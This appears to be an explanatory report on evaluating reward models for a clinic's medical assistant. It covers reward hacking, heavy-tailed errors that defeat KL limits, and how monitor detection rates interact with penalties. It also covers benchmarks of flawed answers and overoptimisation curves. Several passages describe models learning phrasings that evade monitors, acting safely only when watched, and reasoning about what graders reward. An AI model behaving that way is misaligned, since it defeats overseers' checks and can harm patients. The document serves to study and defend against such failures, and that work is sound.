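| Confident and right | 10 | 10 |
| Referral to a doctor | 6 | 4 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 0 |

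The reward model ranks the three replies correctly. But it gives guessing an average score of 5 and referring a score of 4, when their true qualities are 5 and 6, so training on these scores teaches the assistant to guess. This happens because the model scores the referral too low, as reward models tend to do with hedged answers.

Skalse and colleagues proved that such reversals are almost unavoidable. If the set of possible policies allows every small adjustment of probabilities, the score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as true quality, or if either the score or true quality is constant. In the rash example, a useful score would have to match true quality exactly, apart from a change of scale or starting point. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly as well as possible, or to policies that are almost deterministic, does not help. The proof assumes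 a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

The result rules out "unhackable" as a requirement for a reward model that trains a language model, but not for some narrower uses. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, some score is unhackable even though it doesn't match true quality's ordering. One of the paper's examples is a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A score that counts only two of the rooms is safe for choosing among the eight possible plans, but one that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Clinics choosing among five finished versions of an assistant could in principle have a safe score for that choice, though they can't tell from the theorem whether their own score is safe.

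The definition is also stricter than most buyers need, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A score counts as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if the two barely differ in true quality or no training run would ever reach either one. They suggest counting only reversals above some size, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Either version would suit a safety requirement better, but both require specifying the optimiser.

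Best-of-n requires less of the reward model. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, because the choice depends only on the ranking. With the scores in the rash example, best-of-16 would pick the confident, correct reply if one were among the drafts. A scorer can do that only if it can identify the right diagnosis, which the assistant could not.

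The size of the gaps between scores also affects how quickly training improves a model. Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of their stand-in for human judgment without changing their order. Training on the compressed scores raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models that separated likely replies more widely. A safety requirement need not set a minimum spread, because slow learning makes training longer but isn't dangerous.

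### Low average error is not enough

A weaker requirement is that optimisation must not make the policy worse. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a score correlates with true reward on a starting policy's outputs, but optimising the score produces a policy with lower true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. The requirement is easy to test if there is an independent measure of quality. But average quality can improve while the handling of emergencies gets worse, so the clinics would have to apply the test to each kind of harm separately.

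Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on the distribution of data. They measured the outcome by regret, the gap between the true reward a policy achieves and the best achievable. For a given distribution, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of average error, however small, there are realistic distributions on which the reward model meets that level and still produces a policy with high regret. The problem remains when training penalises movement away from the starting policy.

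A reward model with a very low average error can still lead to a harmful policy. Suppose it scores every reply perfectly except for one kind of harmful reply, which it rates 5 points too high. If that kind makes up one in a million of the test replies, the average error is 0.000005, which a tester would probably call excellent. But if the extra 5 points put the harmful reply above every safe one, a policy that maximises the score will write only that kind of reply. To rule out such an error, the tester would have to show that the average error is less than 5 times the frequency of the harmful reply in the test set. If the test set has no such replies, even an average error of zero would not rule it out.

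Improving the test set's coverage of harmful replies helps much more than lowering the average error. If the same harmful replies made up 1% of the test set, the average error would rise to 0.05, and scoring them as a separate group would reveal the full 5-point error. Testers can use the clinics' list of harmful replies to decide what to add, but the list omits harms that nobody thought of.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point also gives some protection. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a lower limit on the true improvement:

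improvement ≥ r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here r is the correlation between score and true reward on the starting policy's outputs, and m is the rise in the average score, in standard deviations. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which, like KL divergence, measures how far the outputs have moved from the starting policy's. The formula gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, m is 1 and χ² is 2, the limit is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so true reward must have risen. If χ² is 5 for the same rise in score, the limit is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement.

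For best-of-n, m and χ² depend only on n if the scores follow a bell curve. The inequality then gives the correlation above which selection cannot lower average quality. This threshold is about 0.76 for 16 drafts, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and selection will often help at a much lower correlation. But a reward model that meets the threshold for 16 drafts may not meet it for 1,000.

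Liu and colleagues' result applies only if the new policy never produces anything the starting policy could not. The correlation does not measure how the reward model would score outputs that the starting policy never produces, so the true reward of those outputs could be arbitrarily bad. Selection meets this condition because every draft comes from the starting policy. After training, however, the policy may often give replies that were previously too rare to appear in any sample used to estimate r, and the estimate then offers little protection in practice.

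### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often cite a small KL divergence as a sign that training has not gone far enough to exploit the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this inference depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They treat the score as the sum of true quality and an error. An error X is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, which means that for every t > 0,

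e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

If the tail is heavy, a policy can achieve any average score, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally writing an enormously overrated reply and otherwise behaving as before. If true quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

Two reward models can differ in their tails. With the first, the share of the starting policy's replies that score above x is 1/x³, a heavy tail. With the second, it is e^(−x), a light tail. A new policy could copy the starting policy except in one of every 1,000 replies, where it writes a reply that scores above 1,000.

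With the heavy tail, the average score rises by 1.5 and the KL divergence is 0.013 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With the light tail, the score rises by 1.0 and the KL divergence is 0.99 nats. If the policy instead writes replies that score above a million one time in a million, the average scores rise by the same amounts, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats with the heavy tail and stays near 1 with the light one. The clinics send 1,000 replies a day, so a policy at 0.013 nats could send one extreme exploit every day while looking almost identical to the model they started with.

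The theorem shows that a KL limit alone is not sufficient evidence. It does not show that ordinary training will find these policies, since they are only one family among many that score well. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound.

The independence condition is hard to meet. In one of the paper's counterexamples, true quality follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad replies correctly, but its scores for middling replies have a random error with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from overrated middling replies, so selecting for ever higher scores returns average quality to the level it had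 before selection. This reward model would meet a requirement that errors average zero, so testers have to look at the replies with the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. Scores for text from a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve. So did one reward model's scores for random strings of tokens, but the other's were ambiguous. They also searched automatically for high-scoring inputs. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

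This is reassuring about heavy tails, but it covers only two fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, and the search tried only a tiny part of the possible inputs. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality fell when they optimised strongly against reward models at OpenAI. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and quality were not independent, but they say those reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

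A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the score, for example by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. That helps in training, where the model could otherwise gain from writing a reply with an enormous score even once in a million times. It doesn't help best-of-16, because squeezing the scores leaves their order unchanged, and it doesn't help the gate if the cut-off moves with the scores. A cap is therefore a reasonable requirement for the clinics' training run but irrelevant to their other two uses.

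### When breaking a rule pays

Developers can also penalise forbidden outputs directly by adding a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects one. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates when the monitor is imperfect. Training favours breaking a rule when the extra reward exceeds the expected penalty. If g is the reward gained by breaking the rule, d the chance of detection and F the penalty, that means

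g > d × F

Suppose the clinics forbid the assistant to change a dose without a doctor's agreement. Changing it anyway resolves the message and earns 1.0, while referring the question earns 0.6, so g is 0.4. If the monitor catches 10% of violations and the penalty is 2, the expected penalty is 0.2, which is less than g, so the assistant still earns more by breaking the rule. The penalty has to exceed 4 before referring the question earns more.

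Raising the penalty further can also discourage permitted answers, because monitors raise false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the dosing answers that the assistant is allowed to give, which also earn 1.0. With a penalty of 30, such an answer earns only 0.4 on average, so training favours referring every dosing question. The penalty must therefore lie between 4 and 20. If the detection rate fell to 1%, with false alarms still at 2%, the minimum would be 40 and the maximum 20, so no penalty would work. A requirement for a monitor used in training needs to specify both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

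The penalty may also be capped. If an assistant caught breaking the rule loses only the reward for that message, breaking the rule has the higher expected reward whenever (1 − d) × 1.0 exceeds 0.6, that is, when detection is below 40%. If a referral earned nothing, breaking the rule would have the higher expected reward at any detection rate below 100%. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, reach the same general conclusion, that penalties capped at the task's reward can fail to deter violations that larger penalties would deter.

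The weakest assumption in the calculation is that d stays fixed. Baum argues that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. The monitor misses some phrasings of a forbidden reply more often than others, and those phrasings receive higher reward, so training makes them more common. A monitor that catches 90% of violations in a test set may catch almost none of those the assistant writes after training, and if it catches none, increasing the penalty has no effect. The clinics should measure d again on the trained assistant's replies.

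The analysis also assumes that behavior follows reward, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the hospital-prediction experiments by Bao and colleagues, an instruction about timing stopped two newer models from using later information, although using it would still have raised the score. EleutherAI had trouble getting models to learn exploits at all. By contrast, *Greed Is Learned* (Che, 2026) found that models of several sizes and families learned to follow a visible incentive when training rewarded them for it. They returned to safe behavior when the incentive was hidden. OpenAI has seen training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader would reward. The inequality is therefore a good guide to which way training pushes, but a poor predictor of how often a particular model will break a rule.

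Che's result also affects how the clinics should test, because an assistant that has learned to respond to a visible incentive would look safe in any test that leaves the incentive out. Baum raises a similar concern that an agent that can distinguish alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to respect rules only during that training. The test messages should therefore include whatever the assistant sees in use, such as a target for messages resolved per day.

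Baum doubts that better monitors can solve the problem, because training can teach the assistant to evade each improved version. This concern applies most to a monitor that contributes to the reward. If the clinics keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to hold replies, no update directly rewards the assistant for evading it. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly retrain the assistant until the second monitor stops flagging its replies, because they are then selecting for replies that the monitor misses.

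## Testing on fixed and reworded examples

The cheapest way to check a reward model against the clinics' list of harmful replies is to pair each one with a good reply to the same message and compare the model's scores. This needs no training and little computing, so the clinics can run it on every reward model they are considering before paying for more demanding tests.

### Building the pairs

Each pair starts with a message like those the assistant will receive. Two doctors write or correct a good reply until they agree on it, and a writer then makes a copy with one flaw from the clinics' list. Suppose a patient asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. The good reply says that a few days is usually fine, but not for anyone on a blood thinner. The flawed copy says that a few days is fine and replaces the blood thinner warning with advice to take the tablets with food.

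The advice about food keeps the two replies the same length. Without it, a reward model that favoured longer replies would pass. Testers should match length within every pair, because the average difference can be zero even when half the flawed replies are 20% longer than their partners and half are 20% shorter. They should also match lists, headings and tone.

Planting only one flaw makes a failure easy to interpret. If the flawed copy also cited an invented guideline, a high score could come from the guideline or from the missing warning, and the clinics would not know which problem to fix.

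When a language model writes the flawed copies, it leaves traces of its own style in all of them, and the reward model may respond to that style instead of the flaw. To check for this, testers can have the same language model rewrite some good replies without adding a flaw. The reward model should score those rewrites about the same as the originals.

The doctors then read each finished pair without knowing which reply has the flaw. If they disagree about which reply is better, the testers should drop the pair, because there is no agreed answer to score the reward model against.

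For each flaw, the testers report the number of pairs and the share in which the good reply scored strictly higher. For the gate, they also count how many flawed replies score above the release cut-off. If the good reply scores 4.1 and the flawed one 3.6, the reward model has ranked the pair correctly, but a cut-off of 3.0 would release both.

### Flaws that an average hides

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) followed much of this procedure to build RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs published with the repair method the paper is named after. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted in New York drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. One of their checks was that the flawed answer was not obviously worse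 for an unrelated reason, such as bad grammar. The flawed answers averaged 1.01 times as many words as the good ones. The other 419 pairs came from an older general-purpose set.

Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 of the pairs. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The results for the eight professional flaws varied much more.

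| Flaw in the worse answer | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases or statutes | 34% | 98% |
| Heavy legal jargon | 61% | 87% |
| Real citations that don't support the point | 46% | 96% |
| One part of a legal test left out | 46% | 79% |
| Burden of proof placed on the wrong party | 87% | 100% |
| Reasoning bent towards what the user wants | 51% | 99% |
| Disclaimers in place of an answer | 64% | 99% |
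| Caveats stripped out | 21% | 77% |

The model that scored 21% was GRM-Llama-3.2, which has 3 billion parameters. It preferred the good answer in 74% of all pairs, but in only 15 of the 70 pairs where the flawed answer was missing its caveats. With 70 pairs, its true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 32%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Even if it had ranked all 70 correctly, its overall average would have risen by less than six points. Choosing the model with the best average would not have avoided the problem, since Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 led with 84% overall and still failed 37% of the caveat pairs.

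GPT-5-mini made these flawed answers by removing hedges such as "likely" and "in most cases" and stating the conclusion as certain. Length cannot explain the result, because 17 of 20 sampled pairs differed by five tokens or fewer, counted with one reward model's tokenizer. By the same count, only 1 of 18 pairs with invented sources matched within five tokens, and the flawed answers were on average 44 tokens longer. Some of the variation on that flaw may therefore reflect a tendency to score longer answers higher.

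Removing a caveat from advice is especially dangerous because the caveat often determines what the reader should do. If "usually fine, but not with a blood thinner" is shortened to "fine", most patients still get the right advice, but the few who take a blood thinner are wrongly told it is safe and could bleed. Those patients cannot notice that a warning is missing, whereas a careful reader could look up an invented citation.

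A policy can also easily learn to exploit the flaw. Almost every piece of advice contains a caveat, so a reward model that penalizes caveats does so in almost every training update. The policy can gain the extra score by dropping just a few words, which barely affects the KL divergence. The clinics' requirement for training rules out this kind of consistent overrating.

Reward models need to be tested for both stripped caveats and empty disclaimers. The four models that did best on the disclaimer pairs preferred the good answer in 93% to 99% of them, but they were the four worst on the caveat pairs, at 21% to 63%. The other four preferred the good answer in 64% to 83% of the disclaimer pairs and 71% to 77% of the caveat pairs. Eight models are too few to be sure, but a general preference for definite answers would produce this pattern, since it would lead a model to reject useful caveats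 along with empty disclaimers. If the clinics tested only for disclaimers, they might choose the reward model most likely to favor answers with missing warnings.

The legal pairs cannot replace the clinics' own pairs, though several of the flaws they test have medical equivalents. For example, leaving out one part of a legal test is like forgetting to ask about allergies. No model scored above 79% on the legal pairs that test for this omission.

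### Errors that nobody planted

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to planted errors because they may not look like the errors that language models make. They instead had four language models answer questions with checkable answers, 32 times each, and tested whether a reward model could pick out the correct answers. On a coding test, many of the reward models chose worse answers once they had more than a certain number to choose from.

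The objection is sound, but sampling can miss rare harms. If the assistant mishandles one emergency in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 replies to emergencies will probably contain no example, and the clinics won't learn how the reward model would score one. They need planted flaws to cover rare harms and sampled replies to find mistakes the doctors didn't list.

### From test accuracy to results in use

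A larger question is whether scores on fixed examples predict how a reward model will perform once a system optimises against it. For best-of-n sampling, the best evidence comes from RewardBench 2, a general-purpose test with 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from real users' unreleased conversations, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. In most of the test, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. This is harder than ranking pairs, because a model that scored the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would put it first only 73% of the time.

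The final score is a plain average over six subjects, which hides differences between them, as the RewardHackBench averages do. The leading model in the paper scored 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on following precise instructions. The paper also uses "safety" in a narrower sense than the clinics need. A typical prompt is a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is a refusal. A reward model could do well on such prompts and still fail to penalize a response that drops a warning about blood thinners.

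The clinics could copy one of the six subjects, which uses prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. For the clinics' version, the correct answers would be several replies that their doctors consider equally good. If the reward model scores one of them much higher than the others, it is rewarding something other than medical quality.

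Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models choose answers. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, all written by the same language model, on seven public tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its choices was 0.87. This is a strong correlation, but the reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Frick and colleagues found that among the best reward models of 2024, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. The correlation of 0.87 is also based on average skill, so the clinics cannot use it to determine how often a reward model would select a rare harmful reply.

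The link was much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised the average to about 60.

Some of the reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores barely improved the language model they were used to train. They had a different lineage, meaning that their developers had built them from a different starting model. Even a small difference in lineage can matter. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, yet reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were poor at training Tulu 3 8B SFT. Loosening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Reward models trained on different prompts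 from those used in the PPO runs also did badly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

If the clinics rebuild a reward model from a published recipe, the published score does not describe their new model, so they have to run the fixed tests again.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had already found the same difference between selection and training in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the quality of the optimised outputs was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Copies with similar accuracy could lead to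 quite different results.

A simple model shows when accuracy would be enough. Suppose again that the score is true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves, with variances σ_q² and σ_e². When selection raises the score by one point, true quality then rises on average by

s = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

and the accuracy on random pairs is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to s = 0.5, which means that half of every point gained in reward score reflects a gain in true quality. At 90% accuracy, s is about 0.90. Under these assumptions, selection never lowers true quality, and a tester could calculate the benefit directly from the accuracy.

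The reward models behaved differently. When one of them was treated as the truth, quality hardly fell as selection became stronger. When another was, quality fell for nearly every copy, including copies of similar accuracy. The damage depends on whether a reward model's mistakes put bad replies at the top, which accuracy doesn't measure because it only counts how many pairs the model gets wrong.

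Which pairs best predict results therefore depends on how the reward model is used. For best-of-n, Wen and colleagues got the highest correlations from pairs that compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, pairs that compared a top response with a middling one worked better, since training pushes the policy towards the top of the range. So the pairs for the clinics' training run should include some that compare an excellent reply with a merely plausible one.

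The evidence conflicts on whether test replies must come from the policy itself. Razin and colleagues found a benefit in the experiment described earlier, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The results may differ because the two groups made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues trained theirs from the same starting model and varied only how many labels were wrong, whereas Razin and colleagues trained theirs on responses from different sources. Clinics choosing among reward models from several developers are closer to the conditions Razin and colleagues studied, so they should still test with their own assistant's replies.

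Low reward variance, like wrong rankings, can cause poor training results. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's likely responses to a prompt. Low variance caused the slow training on compressed scores described earlier. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of the average variance.

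Suppose an assistant is equally likely to write any of four replies, and two reward models score them.

| Reply, from worst to best | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The first model ranks all six pairs correctly, and the second gets one wrong. But the variance is 0.000125 for the first and about 0.082 for the second, roughly 650 times as much. The proven minimum training time is therefore nearly nine times as long with the more accurate model. This calculation depends on the two models using a similar range of scores overall, because multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance without adding information.

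Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may separate one assistant's replies clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's. This may partly explain why reward models of a different lineage did badly, though Malik and colleagues did not test that explanation. If the reward model hardly distinguishes the assistant's replies, a short trial run may reveal no exploits simply because training has barely changed the assistant.

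### Rewording the same pairs

A fixed pair also tests only one wording, but in use, patients misspell drug names and an assistant may write a list instead of a paragraph. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes such changes to existing pairs and tests whether the reward model becomes less confident in the better response. Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response is preferred. It can fall a long way before the ranking changes, so measuring it gives an earlier warning than measuring accuracy.

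Suppose the clinics take eight pairs and replace some words in the replies with synonyms.

| Pair | Original confidence | Confidence after rewording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.91 | −0.02 |

The reward model ranks all eight pairs correctly before and after, but its confidence falls by 0.05 on average. The clinics need to know whether that drop could be due to chance.

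A paired permutation test assumes that rewording has no systematic effect. The labels "original" and "reworded" would then be interchangeable within each pair, so each drop would be as likely to be negative as positive. With eight pairs, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the signs. Only five give an average drop of 0.05 or more: the one where all eight signs are plus, the three where only the 0.01, only the 0.02 or only the 0.03 is minus, and the one in the table, where the 0.01 and the 0.02 are both minus. The p-value, the chance of an average drop at least this large if rewording had no systematic effect, is 5/256, or about 0.02.

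With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to list, so a program tries a random sample of them. If c out of B random combinations give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if 195 of 9,999 combinations give a result that large, the p-value is 196/10,000, again about 0.02. Zang and colleagues chose this method over a standard t-test because the t-test assumes the drops follow a bell curve. They checked 26 reward models and found that nearly all violated this assumption for several kinds of change.

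A small p-value shows that an effect is probably real, but a large enough test will detect even a trivial effect. So Zang and colleagues also calculate an effect size, which is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. Here it is 0.05/0.048, or 1.03. The method reports a weakness only if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, and the effect size exceeds a tolerance margin fixed in advance.

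An effect size is a poor unit for a safety margin because it depends on how consistent a drop is as well as how large. If confidence fell from 0.95 to about 0.94 in every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size would be 2 and nothing important would have changed. If instead 99 pairs out of 100 stayed the same and one fell from 0.95 to 0.05, the effect size would be only 0.1 and the p-value about 0.5. The test would show no weakness, even though the reward model now scored a harmful reply above a safe one. The clinics should set their tolerance as a drop in confidence and have a doctor read every pair whose order reverses.

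They should also require evidence that the reward model is suitable. The method assumes it is suitable unless the data show otherwise, so a test with very few pairs is easy to pass. A stricter rule passes the reward model only if the largest plausible average drop is within tolerance. In the example, an approximate 95% upper limit on the average drop is 0.08, so the reward model would pass with a tolerance of 0.10 but not 0.05. Testing more pairs could narrow the uncertainty.

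### Correcting for many tests

The clinics would try many kinds of change, and each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. If ten changes had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses below a chosen level, here 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/10.

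Suppose the five smallest p-values from the clinics' ten tests are as follows, and the other five are all above 0.1.

| Position | Change | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translation | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Typing errors | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Irrelevant web link | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Synonyms | 0.0195 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Added headings | 0.035 | 0.025 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its threshold, so the clinics report the first four changes as weaknesses. The fifth would also have counted without the correction.

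Zang and colleagues adjust the thresholds by group because changes to responses may be harmful more often than changes to prompts. They divide each threshold by an estimate of the probability that the change has no effect. If that estimate were 0.5 for changes to responses, the threshold for added headings would double to 0.050, and the clinics would report that weakness too.

The correction reduces false alarms, which waste effort on needless repairs, but a missed weakness is usually worse for a patient. For flaws that could cause serious harm, the clinics might reasonably investigate anything with a p-value below 0.05 and use the corrected list only to decide what to repair first.

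### What the audits found

Zang and colleagues applied ten changes to pairs from RM-Bench, a public test set. Five changed the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, or typing errors. The other five changed the responses by swapping in synonyms, adding length, adding structure, translating, or both translating and restructuring.

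On chat questions, the paper's table shows significant drops in confidence for 22 of the 26 reward models. Confidence fell for all 22 when the responses were translated, and for 20 when some words were replaced with synonyms. It also fell for 15 after at least one change to the prompt. (The paper's text gives 21 models as failing on both kinds of change, which does not match its table.) The models were far more stable on mathematics and code, but some of the largest drops were on safety questions.

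Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the RewardBench 2 results but still had significant drops for six of the ten changes. Its confidence rose when the responses became longer or more structured, which is another sign that presentation affects the score. The test detects only drops, so it would not report these increases.

Rewording can introduce or correct errors. In one of the paper's examples, the original response correctly says that the 23rd day of a month beginning on a Monday is a Tuesday, but the lengthened version says it is a Wednesday. In another, replacing words with supposed synonyms changes "roast beef" to "roasted pork belly", which corrects a mistake about a Danish pork dish. A reward model should change its scores in both cases, so some of the measured drops may reflect correct scoring, though nobody knows how many. The danger is greater in medical text, because a paraphrase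 that turns "may" into "will" or drops "not" changes the advice. The doctors have to check reworded pairs as carefully as the originals.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether these weaknesses matter in training. They chose five reward models with low risk on the chat questions and five with high risk, and used each to train two copies of a language model, one on clean text and one on text with similar changes. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the copy trained on altered text did against the copy trained on clean text, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.26 that could easily be due to chance.

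This is good evidence that falling confidence contains information that accuracy misses. But the correlation of −0.88 probably overstates the strength of the relationship, because the ten reward models were picked from the two ends of the scale, and leaving out the middle tends to strengthen a correlation. The outcome was also relative, so a reward model that trained both copies equally badly would have looked robust.

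### What a pass rules out

The audit has the same weakness. A scorer that gave every response the same score would pass every stability test, because its confidence would be 0.5 before and after any rewording. Its low accuracy on the original pairs would reveal the problem, so the clinics need both accuracy and stability results for each flaw.

A failure on these tests is more informative than a pass. If doctors agree that one reply is harmful and the reward model scores it above the safe one, the clinics have found an error they can examine. A pass means only that the testers found no known flaw in the wordings they tried, when nobody was searching for replies that would score highly.

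The lack of a search matters because a person writes a flawed example in whatever words come to mind, while an optimiser favours the words that score best. Suppose the reward model correctly marks down 99 of every 100 ways of leaving out the warning about blood thinners and overrates the other one. It would score 99% on that flaw in a test with one wording per message. But if the assistant wrote 16 independent drafts that all left out the warning in different words, the chance that at least one used an overrated wording would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%.

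## Testing with an optimiser that seeks high scores

Testers can use an optimiser to find wordings that a reward model overrates. In a trial optimisation, they use a search to raise the score as far as possible, then measure the true quality of the results with a method that the search doesn't use. They record how much optimisation it took before quality stopped rising with the score. The search may be best-of-n, a training run or a program that edits text directly.

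### A large scorer in place of people

Most researchers can't afford enough human judgments to draw a smooth curve of true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score is true quality by definition in this setup, so any gap between the two scores is the smaller model's error.

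As optimisation went on, the small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes the losses that eventually outweigh them. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) under the first formula and at d = e^(α/β − 1) under the second.

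For best-of-n, nobody has to measure the KL divergence, because it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 drafts, that is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, so d is about 1.35. Suppose the clinics run a trial and the best fit is α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drafts compared | KL divergence (nats) | d | Predicted gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
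| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Average quality would peak at about 150 drafts, so choosing among 16 would be well short of the peak. Quality would decline slowly after that because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses. The best evidence for it is that it still held when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models withstood optimisation better. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, which they had not expected.

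Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe limit of 4 nats from a best-of-n trial cannot be used to set the safe limit for training. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? A small reward model's top choice from 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice from 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold scorer is itself a reward model with faults, and Gao and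 colleagues say their main limitation is the unmeasured gap between it and what people want.

### How far the curve can be trusted

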